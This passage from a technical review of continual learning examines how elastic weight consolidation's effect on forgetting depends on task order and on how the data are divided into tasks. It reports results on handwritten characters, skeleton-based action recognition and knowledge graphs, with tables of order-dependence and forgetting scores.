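Task order can't affect separate networks, so their OPD comes from chance. EWC's average OPD was about seven times theirs on the ten tasks and four times theirs on the 20. Yoon and colleagues' own method, which adds a small set of task-specific weights to the shared ones, had an OPD close to that of separate networks.

They conclude that networks that grow with each task are more robust to order than fixed ones. This fits the 20-task results, but on the ten tasks the expandable network had a higher average OPD than EWC.

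The disparities were larger on 100 tasks of recognising rotated handwritten characters. EWC's accuracy was 67.5%, 4 points above the uniform penalty's, but its average OPD was also higher, at 14.9 points against 13.4. Under EWC, one task's score varied by 32.9 points across task orders. Using a network with about 16 times as many weights raised EWC's accuracy by 1.2 points, but it also raised the maximum OPD to 40.4 points. These experiments didn't include plain fine-tuning or LwF, so they can't show whether EWC reduces the dependence on order, or by how much.

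*Benchmarking Sensitivity of Continual Graph Learning for Skeleton-Based Action Recognition* fills that gap for one kind of data, the positions of human joints. The network had to recognise actions from these positions, choosing among all the classes. With five tasks of two actions each, the researchers could run all 120 orders, and they repeated the experiment five times. The table gives average / maximum OPD in percentage points for the two datasets.

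| Method | Simple movements | Daily activities |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.7 / 100 | 92.9 / 99.2 |
| EWC | 93.9 / 100 | 85.4 / 94.2 |
| LwF | 63.2 / 75.0 | 78.4 / 93.5 |
| Replay | 58.2 / 80.3 | 39.5 / 53.2 |

With EWC, at least one task on the simpler dataset scored 100% in one order and 0% in another. LwF depended less on order for that dataset, but it was not much better than EWC on the daily activities dataset. There, LwF's average accuracy fell into two groups, and the orders in the higher group all ended with either drinking and eating or brushing teeth and hair.

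These figures can't be compared directly with Yoon and colleagues', because the study didn't give the network the task's identity and ran 120 orders instead of five. A low OPD, like a small order spread, is desirable only if the scores are high.

*Hessian Aware Low-Rank Perturbation for Order-Robust Continual Learning* (2023) later applied the measure to image tasks, partly in Yoon and colleagues' original orders. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (2025) used it for different class orders, and *Merge before Forget* (2025) used it for the language model Llama-2-7B-chat.

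### How the data are divided into tasks

EWC's measured benefit also depends on how the data is divided into tasks. Jhajj and Lin tested this in *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*. A knowledge graph is a collection of facts that each link two entities by a relation, such as "Paris", "capital of", "France". Their model learns a list of numbers for each entity and relation, so that adding the first entity's numbers to the relation's gives roughly the second entity's. It then has to predict missing facts.

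One study divided 272,115 facts into four tasks in two ways. The first put all facts with the same relation into the same task, so each task had about 59 relations of its own. The second shuffled the facts and cut them into four equal parts, so most relations appeared in several tasks.

The score is mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the right answer's position in the model's ranked list, so a right answer in fourth place counts as 0.25. The table shows forgetting in points on a scale of 0 to 100, with the standard deviation over five seeds.

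| Division | Fine-tuning | EWC, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| By relation | 12.62 ± 0.35 | 6.85 ± 0.33 |
| At random | 2.81 ± 0.34 | 5.08 ± 0.22 |

EWC cut forgetting by almost half when the tasks had different relations, but nearly doubled it when the facts were shuffled. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance. With shuffled facts, each new task gives the model more practice on the old relations, and EWC's penalty may hold back changes that would have helped the old tasks too.

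The gap between the two divisions shrinks from 9.8 points with fine-tuning to 1.8 with EWC. Jhajj and Lin suggest that good methods can work across different ways of constructing tasks, but part of the gap closed because EWC made forgetting worse on the shuffled facts. They don't give final scores for the shuffled division, so it is unclear whether EWC also made the model less accurate.

The results also depend on the penalty strength, λ. Jhajj and Lin call λ = 10 the best setting because it had the least forgetting. But with the tasks divided by relation, λ = 1 had a higher final score, at 0.250 compared with 0.242 for λ = 10 and 0.206 for fine-tuning. On the shuffled facts, λ = 1 also led to less forgetting than λ = 10, at 3.9 points, though more than fine-tuning.
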